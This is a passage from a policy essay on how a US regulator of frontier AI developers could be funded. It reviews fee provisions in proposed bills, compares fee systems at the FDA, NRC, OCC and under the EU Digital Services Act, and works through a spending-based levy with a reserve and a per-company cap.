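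The draft would also let the center's director charge fees to large frontier developers and to the independent verification organizations it licenses. The director would set the fees by regulation after public comment, and they could not exceed the center's costs. The money would go into a separate account that the director could spend from without waiting for Congress, and unspent money could carry over from year to year. This is the best funding provision in any of the American proposals, because a late spending bill would not stop the center's work.

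The draft's fee section has three weaknesses. The fees can recover the cost of everything the center does, so developers could be paying for its work on detecting fraud or listing occupations that need AI training. The draft does not specify whether the director must subtract the $100 million from Congress before calculating the fees. The section's three-year limit would end the fees just as the center had learned how to set them.

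In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill from Obernolte that would authorize only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. By the estimate above, $20 million would not pay for 100 staff. In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill with $100 million a year before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

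The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the regulator many more duties and almost no money. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. If two officials kept the register at $300,000 a year each and six companies split the cost equally, each company would pay $100,000 a year. The bill authorizes no appropriation and provides no money for licensing verifiers, reading incident reports or preparing emergency orders. Congress could still provide money in a spending bill, but the Under Secretary would have to compete for it with the rest of the Commerce Department.

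The Under Secretary might not be able to spend the registration fees. American agencies must pay money they collect into the Treasury's general fund unless a law lets them keep it, and the bill doesn't create an account for the fees. Congress should add a separate account like the one in the June draft.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would fund a new charter authority from charter fees and use civil penalties for payments to the public called AI Bonds, Broadband Breakfast reports. Keeping the penalties away from the authority is sensible. But the framework gives no amount or payment schedule for the fees. Charters would last ten years, so a fee due only with each application would bring in a lot of money in the first year and very little for the next nine, while the authority would have to run isolated testing facilities throughout. An annual fee would avoid this problem.

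### How established regulators are paid

The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992. In fiscal 2026 an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and companies also paid about $442,000 a year for each approved product covered by the programme. The fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The agency keeps most or all of the application fee even if it rejects the drug, so it does not earn more by approving one. By law, it can collect the fees only if Congress provides a minimum amount of public funding, so lawmakers cannot replace all the taxpayers' money with the industry's.

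The US Food and Drug Administration needs annual permission from Congress to collect and spend the fees it charges drug companies. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee, even from companies willing to pay. A similar rule for an AI regulator would let an unrelated budget dispute delay the release of AI models.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2025, and the law requires it to recover nearly all of that from the industry, apart from certain excluded activities. It charges applicants by the hour, at $318 in 2025, and operators pay more than $5 million a year for each reactor. Hourly billing matches the fee to the work, but a slow review both delays the applicant and raises its fees. In 2024 Congress told the commission to cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced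 reactors, and the new rate is less than half the ordinary one.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, receives no annual appropriation. It raised more than $1 billion in fiscal 2024, almost all of it from assessments that banks pay twice a year. The assessment rises with a bank's assets, and a bank in poor condition pays a surcharge because it needs more supervision. An AI regulator could similarly charge more to a developer that had failed an audit. The surcharge should cover only the cost of the extra work, so that the regulator does not profit from finding faults.

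The European Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The fees came to about €45 million in 2023 and €58 million in 2024. The Commission divides its costs among the services mainly by their number of users in the EU, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, partly over how the Commission had counted users.

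In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for both companies because the Commission had set out the counting method in the individual fee decisions. It should have used a delegated act, a general legal measure that Parliament and the member states can block. The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so the Commission had time to adopt the method properly and did not have to refund the money at once. The error was procedural, but it put the legal basis of two large payers' fees in doubt for almost two years.

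Under the profit cap, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and profitable companies cover its share. This would be a worse problem in AI, because a frontier developer can spend tens of billions of dollars and still report a loss. It could need the most supervision and pay none of the cost. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no similar fee for developers of general-purpose models. If the EU adds one, it should base it on spending or computing power.

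### Money outside the annual budget

In the United States, companies have also argued that permanent funding is unconstitutional. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap set by law, without a yearly vote in Congress. Lenders said this broke the Constitution's rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation made by law. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two. It held that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending it for stated purposes. Congress could therefore give an AI regulator permanent funding, whether from the Treasury or from a levy.

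The bureau's later history shows that permanent funding protects an agency only to a point. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter, saying the bureau already had enough. In July Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap by almost half. The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve's losses left the bureau no lawful source of money, but a judge rejected this argument in December. A statute for an AI regulator should make the transfer automatic, so that a hostile director cannot cut off the agency's funding by failing to request it.

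### Does industry money soften a regulator?

The drug fees are the best-known evidence. Companies agreed to pay them in return for review deadlines. Every five years, the agency negotiates new targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees. The current arrangement expires in September 2027. If the agency missed its targets, it would have a harder time getting the fees renewed and could lose much of its staff.

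Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, whose 2008 study of these deadlines came up in connection with licensing, first examined when the agency had approved new drugs since 1950. After the deadlines began, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
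|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The estimates have wide intervals, and agency officials also disputed the data. In a letter to the journal, they reported finding no significant link when they used the agency's own records. In a 2012 paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

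The 2012 results suggest that drugs approved just before the deadline did worse than those approved after it. Approval dates were not random, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Reviewers may take longer over drugs that worry them, and those drugs may be riskier whatever the deadline. But if that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly as those approved just before it.

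Even if the deadlines caused some harm, the fees may have done more good. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its upper estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn was about 56,000 years. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the agency could work faster without necessarily reviewing each drug less thoroughly. An AI regulator could collect fees while Congress set the deadlines, so that companies would not bargain over both at once.

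A clearer warning comes from banking, where the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by assessments on savings institutions, which could often leave its supervision by changing their charter. Washington Mutual, the largest institution it supervised, provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office from the Comptroller's supervision. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and a Senate investigation found that the office had identified serious problems for years without forcing the bank to fix them. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

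The office's managers also believed in light supervision, so fees alone did not cause this. But a regulator that can lose a seventh of its income when one bank changes its charter has a strong reason to keep that bank happy. Companies should not be able to choose their regulator, and the budget of an official who examines a company should not depend on that company's payments.

### A levy in numbers

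Suppose the regulator needs $100 million a year and the companies it supervises spend $100 billion on AI. The rate is

$100 million / $100 billion = 0.1%.

A company with 40% of the spending pays $40 million, and one with 5% pays $5 million. Neither sum would noticeably affect what the company can build.

If the largest company leaves the market, the same rate raises only $60 million. To restore the budget, the regulator would have to charge the others

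$100 million / $60 billion ≈ 0.167%,

and the company that paid $5 million would now owe about $8.3 million. The nuclear industry had a similar problem when reactors closed and the rest had to share the commission's fixed costs, and a law signed in January 2019 capped the annual fee per reactor from fiscal 2021. The regulator would save some money with one developer fewer to examine, but it would still need its lawyers, its secure computers and most of its specialists.

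A company that spends $40 billion on AI is more likely to contest an annual $40 million bill than to give up its American customers to avoid it. If it withheld payment during a two-year lawsuit, the regulator would be short $80 million. The law should therefore require companies to pay first and entitle them to a refund with interest if they win.

A $50 million reserve would cover what that rule doesn't. It could replace a missing $40 million a year for 15 months, long enough to set a new rate. Congress could provide the reserve when it creates the regulator, or companies could pay an extra 10% for five years. To make the regulator less dependent on the largest company, Congress could also limit any one company's share to 25% of the total. The largest would then pay $25 million, and the others would pay 0.125% of their spending, a quarter more than before. If the largest left, the reserve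 would last two years.

The formula should leave officials as little choice as possible about what each company pays. Congress could fix the total, adjust it for inflation and the number of models under supervision, and split it among companies in proportion to their audited spending in the previous year. Charging a fixed 0.1% of AI spending would be simpler, but the regulator's budget would then rise and fall in proportion to that spending. It would shrink in a slump, when developers might also be cutting their safety teams.

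A levy could use the FRONTIER Act's definition of AI-related development expenditures but exclude spending on security and evaluation, which the Act counts. Under the Act's definition, a developer that spent another $100 million on testing its models would owe an extra $100,000. The exclusion would remove this small penalty on safety work, but auditors would have to check that companies did not relabel ordinary training as evaluation.
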